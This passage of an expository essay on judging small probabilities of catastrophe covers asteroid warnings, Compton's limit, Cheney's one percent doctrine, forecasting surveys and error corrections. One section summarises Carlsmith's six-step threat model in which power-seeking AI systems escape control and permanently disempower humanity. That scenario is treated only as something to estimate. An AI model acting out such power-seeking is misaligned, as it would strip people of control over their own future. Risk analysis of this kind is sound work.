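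The same principle limits how often estimates can become alarming. If estimates are sound, asteroids rated at 10% hit one time in ten. If a fifth of all asteroids rated at 1.3% later reached 10%, then 2% of all those rated at 1.3% would hit, which is too many. So at most 13% of them can ever reach 10%.

IAWN will therefore nearly always withdraw a warning issued at just over 1%, and a withdrawal is not evidence of a mistake. The threshold seems sensible because a warning requires little, mainly telescope time and some planning, and because waiting can make a response harder. After April 2025, nobody expected to see 2024 YR4 again until 2028. At an IAWN meeting in October 2025, participants heard that if the threat to Earth had remained, starting to prepare a response in 2026 would have been extremely challenging, though not necessarily too late.

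### Compton's three in a million

In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether the heat of an explosion might start a fusion reaction that spread through the air or the oceans and destroyed all life. The novelist Pearl Buck later discussed this with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and wrote in a 1959 article that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

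There are good reasons to doubt the figure of three in a million. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), does not mention it and recalls a stricter condition, that the bomb must never be made unless the physicists reached a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. The known calculations did not produce a probability either. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that burning nitrogen would lose more energy as radiation than it would release. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical work, insisted in 1976 that there had never been any chance of igniting the atmosphere. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have later put a number on a judgement that originally had none.

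The limit is worth testing even if it isn't genuine. It has two merits: it is far lower than the limits for ordinary accidents, as it should be when everyone could die, and a result above it would have stopped the project.

But Compton's limit of three in a million is less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so it amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, HSE's rule would limit the risk of killing everyone to about 1 in 230 billion a year. HSE intends the rule only for industrial sites, and no calculation about a new weapon could be trusted to that precision, but the comparison still shows how much risk Compton's limit would allow. A fixed limit also ignores the reason for taking the risk. Compton's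 colleagues feared that Germany would build the bomb first, which could justify accepting some danger that mere curiosity could not.

### The one percent doctrine

Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) describes a much more demanding rule. In November 2001, US officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

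Cheney was right not to dismiss a 1% chance. A nuclear explosion in a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so a 1% chance of one amounts to thousands of expected deaths and justifies considerable expense. He was also talking about how to respond to the threat, and didn't claim that it was certain.

Treating a 1% chance as a certainty is a mistake. In the earlier example, a precaution halves the chance of losing £100 million. It is worth £0.5 million if the chance of the loss is 1% and £50 million if the loss is certain, so someone following the doctrine would pay up to 100 times what the protection is worth. The doctrine also gives no reason to treat a 1% chance as a certainty but not a 0.9% chance.

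The doctrine can even contradict itself, because responses carry risks of their own. Suppose bombing a suspected weapons site has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war. The doctrine treats that war as certain too, so it requires both bombing the site and leaving it alone. Comparing the probabilities would show which danger is greater, but the doctrine rounds both up to 100%.

In January 2025, the rule of treating a 1% chance as a certainty would have required governments to assume that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit somewhere along a corridor from the eastern Pacific to South Asia. Astronomers kept observing it and ruled out nearly all the danger within four weeks. Terrorists are harder to observe than asteroids, and they may act while investigators are still gathering evidence. That can justify acting sooner, or on weaker evidence, but the harm that waiting could allow still has to be multiplied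 by its 1% probability.

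## Where do estimates between 1% and 10% come from, and how accurate are they?

Astronomers calculated the 1.3% for asteroid 2024 YR4 from measurements of its orbit, while no one has reported a calculation behind Cheney's 1%. Most published estimates of the probability of a global catastrophe are better grounded than Cheney's but less so than the asteroid estimate. People make them by counting past events where there are any, multiplying guessed probabilities for a series of steps, or taking the median answer from a group of experts or practised forecasters.

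### Counting past events

In 2022, the scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate that an asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity has about a 1 in 300 million chance of hitting Earth in the next century.

Humanity's survival so far suggests that the total risk of extinction from natural causes is low. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If volcanoes, asteroids and other natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping the species out in each century, it would have had about 1 chance in 500 million of lasting this long. This argument needs care, because nobody could have been around to record the opposite result. Still, if an estimate of the chance of extinction this century is between 1% and 10%, most of that risk has to come from dangers that people have created.

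Those dangers have short records. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance were 3.6% every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going 81 years without such use, and a yearly chance of nearly zero fits the record too. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to turn such a record into a single estimate, adds one imaginary year with the event and one without it. That gives 1 in 83, or 1.2% a year. So an estimate of about 1% a year can reflect little more than eighty-odd years without the event. For a machine taking power from humanity, there is no sensible year from which to start counting.

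### Carlsmith's six steps

When there are no past cases to count, one can break the event into steps and guess the probability of each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for the possibility that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
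|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive anyway | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
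| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and asked readers to treat it as very tentative. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Low guesses at every step gave a product of about 1%, and high guesses gave about 40%. The range is this wide because errors in the same direction multiply. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%, though nobody could say with confidence that 40% is a better guess than 50% for any one of them. By Carlsmith's own account, then, 5% was not a robust estimate, since further evidence or another reasonable method could well change it substantially.

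In May 2022, thirteen months after publishing the report, Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate above 10%. If faster progress in AI affects only the first step, it cannot fully explain this increase, because even complete certainty about that step would raise the product only to 7.9%. Carlsmith must also have become more worried about some later step, or about routes to catastrophe outside the chain.

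The first step now looks more likely than it did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, most experts on a 2026 panel expected artificial general intelligence before 2100, with a median date of 2050, twenty years before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. The panel's definition of general intelligence doesn't exactly match Carlsmith's, but one advantage of a chain of estimates is that readers can change one number and see how the total changes. They can also see which steps they disagree with. The philosopher David Thorstad, pressed in 2021 for his own figure for 2070, gave 0.00002%, which is 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's.

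### The routes a chain leaves out

A product of six steps gives the probability that all six happen. The catastrophe might also happen some other way. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or a system might come into use by accident although nobody found it attractive. Let r be the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if at least one of the six steps fails. The full probability is then

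5.1% + 94.9% × r.

If r is 1%, the total is about 6%. If r is 5%, it is 9.9%, nearly double the original product. Carlsmith accepts that this makes the product a lower bound, but he would add only a percentage point or two, which amounts to setting r at 1% or 2%. He says he would feel much less worried if he learned that one of the steps was false. This is a substantive opinion about the world, and anyone who uses the product alone as an estimate assumes, without saying so, that r is zero.

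Long chains push the total down in a second way. People are reluctant to call any step in an uncertain story more than 80% or 90% likely, so the total depends on how many steps they divide the story into. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, and twenty multiply to about 1%. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. The fifth step is the probability that humanity loses power in a world where AI systems have escaped control and done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictured today's world instead might say 10%, which would lower the total from 5.1% to 1.3%.

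The same technique can make survival look unlikely. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe requires developers to find a reliable way of controlling powerful systems (80%), every major developer to use it (70%), nobody to steal or copy an uncontrolled version (80%), and the method to keep working as the systems improve (70%). The product is 31%, which leaves a 69% chance of disaster. These numbers are invented, but each looks no less sensible than Carlsmith's. Survival looks unlikely because the calculation again leaves out other routes, such as governments banning the systems or the systems turning out to be fairly harmless.

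Chains can still be useful, because some events do require many things to go wrong. Carlsmith points out that a forecaster who guesses the final answer directly may still be relying on those steps without stating them. To check his estimate, he regrouped the argument into three steps of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. That is close to his six-step answer, but he admits he already had that answer in mind, so the agreement is weak evidence. A better check would come from someone who had never seen the first chain. Carlsmith also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already concerned about it.

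### Asking experts

Asking many people is one way to reduce the effect of a single author's bias. Individual experts differ widely in which outcomes, if any, they will put a number on. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind would say only that the chance is "not zero", and that anything more precise would be a guess.

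Unlike these scattered remarks, surveys show how estimates are distributed among researchers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes a 2024 survey of 2,778 researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would have consequences as serious as human extinction. Those percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of catastrophe, and the other 48.6% to 62.2% gave a figure below 10%.

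Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert in predicting its effects on the world, and the people who work on a danger are rarely a random sample of those who could work on it. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100, but someone who thought the risk was one in a million probably wouldn't have attended.

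### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to test whether people with opposing views could argue each other into agreement. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants forecast individually, then argued in teams, and could win money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. The table also includes a separate survey of 912 college graduates.

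| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Median graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% | – |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |

The two groups' medians differed by about a factor of two on catastrophe, six on extinction and eight on extinction from AI. The medians don't show how much individuals disagreed. In the tournament's published data, superforecasters' answers about AI differ by factors of up to 100 billion.

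Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They find this puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions where no result would embarrass them for decades. Participants who worried most about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

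The set-up may have contributed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on written comments, often typed hastily by anonymous teammates who took a week to reply. One had wanted to set up calls to find the source of the disagreements.

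A later project gave people much more time, and the gap still hardly closed. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament research, described the project in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *#200*. Half of its 22 participants were worried about AI, and their estimates of the risk from it by 2100 centred on 25%. The other half were sceptics, whose estimates centred on 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments well. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best one they found would, in expectation, close the 25-point gap by about one percentage point.

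The two camps were closer on other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. For a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the disagreement between 25% and 0.1% was therefore about when the danger would come. A sceptic who expects the same disaster in 2300 would give a low estimate for this century without being confident that AI is safe.

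### Who turned out to be right so far?

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on them. Both did far better than the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

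Both groups made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, and both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
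| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four events were unrelated, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view would be about 65. But they are closely related, since a general surge in AI ability would produce all four, so the true ratio is probably closer to that of a single question, between two and four. This evidence concerns how fast AI improves, and the experts could have been right about that but wrong about extinction. They were less accurate than the superforecasters on green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, because they expected too much progress.

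The Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between how accurately people forecast in the short run and how high they estimated the probability of catastrophe. Nothing in the record so far justifies choosing the experts' 6% over the superforecasters' 1%, or the reverse.

### The newest panels

Two more recent studies seem to disagree greatly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. A panel surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave estimates up to a couple of hundred times lower for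 nearly the same date. That panel considered one scenario in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

| Study | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.08% |
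| The same, rapid progress | The same | 2030 | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | The same | 2100 | 2% |
| The same, rapid progress | The same | 2100 | 10% |

Most of the difference comes from how the studies define "catastrophe". Ten per cent of humanity is over 800 million people, so one study's threshold for deaths is 800 times the other's. The threshold in money is even easier to reach. Hurricane Katrina alone would have met it, having cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars by a figure that Carlsmith quotes. Saeri and colleagues also report the mean answer, whereas the other panel's figures are medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%.

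Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk from one side of 10% to the other. Their numbers are more useful for ranking the 24 risks than for calculating expected value where human survival is at stake.

The 2026 panel's figures depend on which scenario comes true. Someone who considers the scenarios equally likely, and ignores everything in between, would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. The panel's superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, higher than the experts' 62%. A forecaster can expect a disaster of that size without expecting one that kills a tenth of humanity, and some panellists thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before the largest could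 happen.

### One in fifteen million

How a survey asks for a probability can affect the estimate more than whom it asks. The 912 graduates in the tournament's public survey gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" instead. They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

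| Event by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, the first method implies 400 million expected deaths from extinction, and the second implies about 530 deaths. A person using Buffon's threshold would have to take the danger seriously under the first method but could ignore it under the second.

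The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which caused the difference in answers. One reader of the results proposed separating the two by giving people percentages with very rare examples, and odds with common ones, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die. Another reader offered a plausible explanation for the whole effect, which is that many people believe only that extinction is possible but very unlikely. They usually see percentages for things like elections, where 1% or 5% already sounds low, and odds for lotteries, where "very unlikely" means one in millions. If so, neither answer measures the graduates' credence, because most of them probably had no credence that precise.

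The effect is probably smaller among experts, but it could still be large. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among people who had already thought about the subject. If asking for odds lowered the experts' 3% estimate for AI by a factor of only 1,000, it would become 1 in 33,000. The most suspect estimates are round numbers such as 1% and 5% from people who have never compared them with anything. One way to compare them is to use bets on balls drawn from a bag, as in the earlier test for credences below 5%.

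Professionals also give different answers to logically equivalent questions. In the survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some AI researchers named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. Both questions measure the same curve of probability over time, yet the answers differed on every prediction in the survey. The organisers averaged them into a single curve, which doesn't show which version was closer to the truth.

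### How people weigh 1%, 5% and 10%

Readers can misjudge a risk because of how the forecaster's estimate is written. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a "5% chance" less risky than "1 in 20", although the two are equal. Percentages had the opposite effect on the graduates' own estimates, leading them to state a much higher risk. The recommended remedy is to give both forms, for example "5%, or five out of every 100".

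Even a number that everyone understands may not influence choices in proportion to its size. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money. Their median value for a 5% chance of $100 was $14, nearly three times its expected value of $5. To describe such choices, Tversky and Kahneman replaced each probability p with a decision weight

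w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability.

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |

These weights describe the students' choices rather than their beliefs. The students knew that 5% meant 5%, but chose as though it were higher. For a loss, a tenfold rise in probability from 1% to 10% increases the weight only about fourfold, so people respond too strongly to a 1% risk and too weakly to the difference between 1% and 10%. The earlier precaution against a £100 million loss costs £1 million, but is worth only £0.5 million on average at a baseline risk of 1%. Someone who applied these weights and counted every pound equally would value it at about £1.5 million and buy it.

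The curve describes students' choices among modest sums, and nobody has fitted it to decisions about extinction. It also applies only when people are told the probability. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared two ways of learning about the same gambles. Some participants read the odds, while others pressed buttons to sample the outcomes as often as they liked before making one real choice. In one problem, participants chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was the choice of 64% of those who read the odds, compared with only 28% of those who sampled the outcomes.

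Luck explains a good part of this. People typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, seven or eight for each option, which left a 43% to 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Their samples were too small to reveal it, and discounting something they had never seen wasn't irrational. Recorded history is a similarly small sample for global catastrophes. Someone who relies on experience may give them no weight, while someone who has just read "5%" in a survey may treat it as 11%.

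### Why it is hard to check

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none of them happens. The record looks excellent. But if the true chance had been 3% each time, there would still be a probability of

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8%

that none would happen. About one time in twenty, then, a forecaster who was wrong by a factor of three would have nothing to show for it, even after 100 forecasts.

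| True chance of each event | Events expected in 100 forecasts | No events in 100 | No events in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 3% | 3 | 4.8% | 54% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.003% | 12% |

A hundred forecasts are therefore enough to tell 1% from 10%, but not to reliably tell 1% from 3%. As a rule of thumb, n forecasts without an event rule out chances much above 3/n. Testing a claim of one in a million this way would take about three million forecasts.

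Real forecasts about catastrophe are also far from independent. Someone who underestimates how quickly AI improves will be wrong about a dozen AI questions together, so the twelve questions test their accuracy little better than one would. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that many of their answers reflected a general sense of how fragile the world is.

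Waiting will not reveal much about which extinction forecasts are more accurate, because survival is weak evidence and nobody would be left to use the much stronger evidence that extinction would provide. If one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 1% and another gives it 10%, they give survival 99% and 90%, so survival would favour the first by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Even between the sceptics' 0.1% and the worried group's 25%, the ratio would be just 1.3.

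Researchers have to rely on questions that will have answers sooner. The tournament's next set of questions will be resolved in 2030, and one asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. A yes would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', while a no would be less than 1.1 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'.

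## How should a small probability be corrected for errors in the reasoning behind it?

People can ask how likely the reasoning behind an estimate is to be wrong even when they can't yet check the estimate against events. When the estimate is tiny, the chance of such an error can matter more than the estimate.

### One in a billion, if the argument is sound

Suppose a safety report calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), that is the probability of disaster only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

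P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the probability of disaster would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. This possibility adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ to the total, so the overall probability of disaster is about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure.

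The corrected probability would still be about one in ten million if the report had calculated one in a trillion, or zero. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the chance of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Anyone who adopted that figure as a credence would have to be about equally sure that no mistake in the physics could allow a disaster.

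Careful arguments fail more often than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Some errors are slips in calculation. Hospitals, for example, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even when lives are at stake. Other errors are in the model, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected lithium-7's contribution. Sometimes the background theory is incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

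One study of an American particle collider estimated the risk that it would turn the planet into an exotic form of matter at below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the calculated risk. It did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had run for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if the planet had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected bound was lower, at one in a trillion per year.

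The hardest number to estimate in the formula is the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, that risk would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without further argument. But a mistake in a proof of safety leaves people with the estimate they would have had without the proof, which could be well below 0.15%, because the mistake isn't itself evidence of danger.

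A second, independent argument greatly reduces the chance that errors in reasoning undermine the conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Physicists used two arguments to assess the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars we can still see.

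Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though no argument that doing so is safe can be perfect. They say that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to itself. Someone who is 90% sure that the method is mistaken, and that the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, should still raise that estimate to about one in 100 million.

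At 5% the correction is much smaller. If there is an 80% chance that 5% is right and a 20% chance that the right figure is 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%. The £1 million precaution described earlier, with its break-even probability of 2%, is still worth buying. To reject it, the buyer would have to be more than 75% sure that the right figure is 1%. The original estimate can also be too low. If the alternative to 5% were 20% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate would be 8%.

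### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Errors do more damage when someone compares many estimates and picks the highest, because that estimate is probably highest partly by luck. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest illustration, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The paper contained a calculation error, and their *Correction* (2007) replaced some of its figures for the expected disappointment, but the general pattern remained.

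If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, despite the optimizer's curse. In *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the mistake is to expect the chosen option to do as well as its estimate.

The option with the highest estimate can be a poor choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half had estimates with a typical error of 50 lives, and half were speculative, with a typical error of 200. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose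 the highest estimate overall.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, for a case where the average true effect is zero, is to multiply each estimate by

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true effects)²).

That gives 0.8 for the well-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 in the first group and 50 in the second. The discount depends on the ratio of the two spreads, so for the same error it should be smaller in a field where projects really differ enormously. Work on catastrophes may be such a field, with the best projects doing vastly more good than the typical one.

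In practice, nobody observes either spread directly. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) considers such corrections unrealistic where uncertainty is deep. The charity evaluator GiveWell adjusts individual inputs instead. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from one experiment. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell says that such adjustments mostly deal with the optimizer's curse. titotal isn't fully convinced, because the adjustments treat each programme separately and the curse comes from comparing programmes.

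### Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment

GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had used similar reasoning against Pascal's mugging in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. That rule gives the first restaurant a score of 3.97 and the second 4.70.

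For charities, Karnofsky replaces the imaginary reviews with a prior based on experience of projects in general. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the new estimate be e, with an error of standard deviation t. If both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

(m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²).

Each figure counts in proportion to its precision. Suppose projects of some kind save 20 lives per million dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and somebody estimates that a new one would save 100.

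| Standard error of the new estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 lives | 84 |
| 10 lives | 60 |
| 30 lives | 28 |
| 100 lives | 21 |

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a mugger promises a benefit of X, with an error as large as X. The formula then gives an expected benefit of X / (X² + 1), which falls from about 0.1 for a promise of 10 to about 0.001 for a promise of 1,000.

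Karnofsky thinks the more common concession is far too weak. Someone who says that a claimed benefit of X is 99.99% likely to be worthless still values it at X/10,000, and the mugger can make that as large as he likes by raising X. In the comments, Karnofsky criticized *Probing the Improbable* for using the same method, citing the passage that allows a 90% chance that its authors are wrong. Toby Ord, a co-author, replied that he accepted adjusting estimates towards a prior but denied that the right prior in such cases is a bell curve.

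The two corrections are similar because both move an estimate towards what one would have believed without the argument. This raises a calculated risk of one in a billion and lowers the estimated value of a promise of a trillion lives. For a 5% estimate of catastrophe, the direction depends on whether one's prior is above or below 5%, which people often disagree about.

### Does the adjustment defeat the case for reducing existential risk?

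Steven Kaas answered Karnofsky in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), an essay funded by MIRI. Kaas accepts that shaky estimates need adjusting but argues that the adjustment defeats the case for existential risk charities only if the prior already practically rules them out. Under Karnofsky's bell-curve prior, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean.

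The answer depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a project claims to do 1,000 times as much good as a typical one. Under Karnofsky's formula for the mugger, the project is worth 0.001. Under a prior with a 1% chance that the claim is right and a 99% chance that the project is worthless, it is worth 10. The answers differ by a factor of 10,000 because under the bell curve the claim has almost no chance of being true.

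Kaas gives evidence that such projects exist. Vaccinating children in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones, which would be nearly impossible if cost-effectiveness followed a bell curve. He also estimates that a search costing about $100 million ruled out an imminent asteroid impact big enough to cause extinction. If the risk was one in a million per century, the search cost roughly $10,000 per life saved, counting only people now alive. He puts international aid at about $1,000 per life, so the search is the better buy only for someone who also gives substantial weight to future generations.

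The researcher Carl Shulman turned the objection into a parody. If humanity has a fair chance of a vast future, then protecting it from asteroids does immense good. But under Karnofsky's prior no charity can do immense good, so it would follow that humanity has no such future. Like the leverage penalty, the prior is designed to stop muggers but also implies conclusions about unrelated facts.

Kaas also warns against counting the same doubt twice. In the table above, the estimate of 100 lives with a standard error of 30 became 28. If the charity had already made that adjustment and published 28, a donor who treated the figure as raw data and adjusted it again would get 21.

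Karnofsky replied that the adjustment defeats the case for a charity that offers no strong argument for its own effectiveness and relies on the claim that even a tiny chance would be enough. He said he had never thought it defeated the case for existential risk charity in general. He explained that his prior describes how much better one action is than the alternatives, so it doesn't make any particular event extremely improbable. If one action seems to have a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another seems to have an even chance of saving one life, the comparison may overrate the first or underrate the second. For example, the person saved by the second may help others, with some small chance of an enormous effect.

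With this answer, Karnofsky gives up much of what the formula seemed to prove. The formula alone would lead us to dismiss any sufficiently large claim that rests on a rough estimate, while under his reply the judgment depends on how good the supporting argument is. His reply also fits Russell's conclusion about Pascal's errors. Allowing for them can't stop a mugger who is free to raise his offer, but it can help a donor choose between bednets and a speculative project, since nobody is raising the project's promised payoff to offset her doubts.

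### Unlikely or unsupported?

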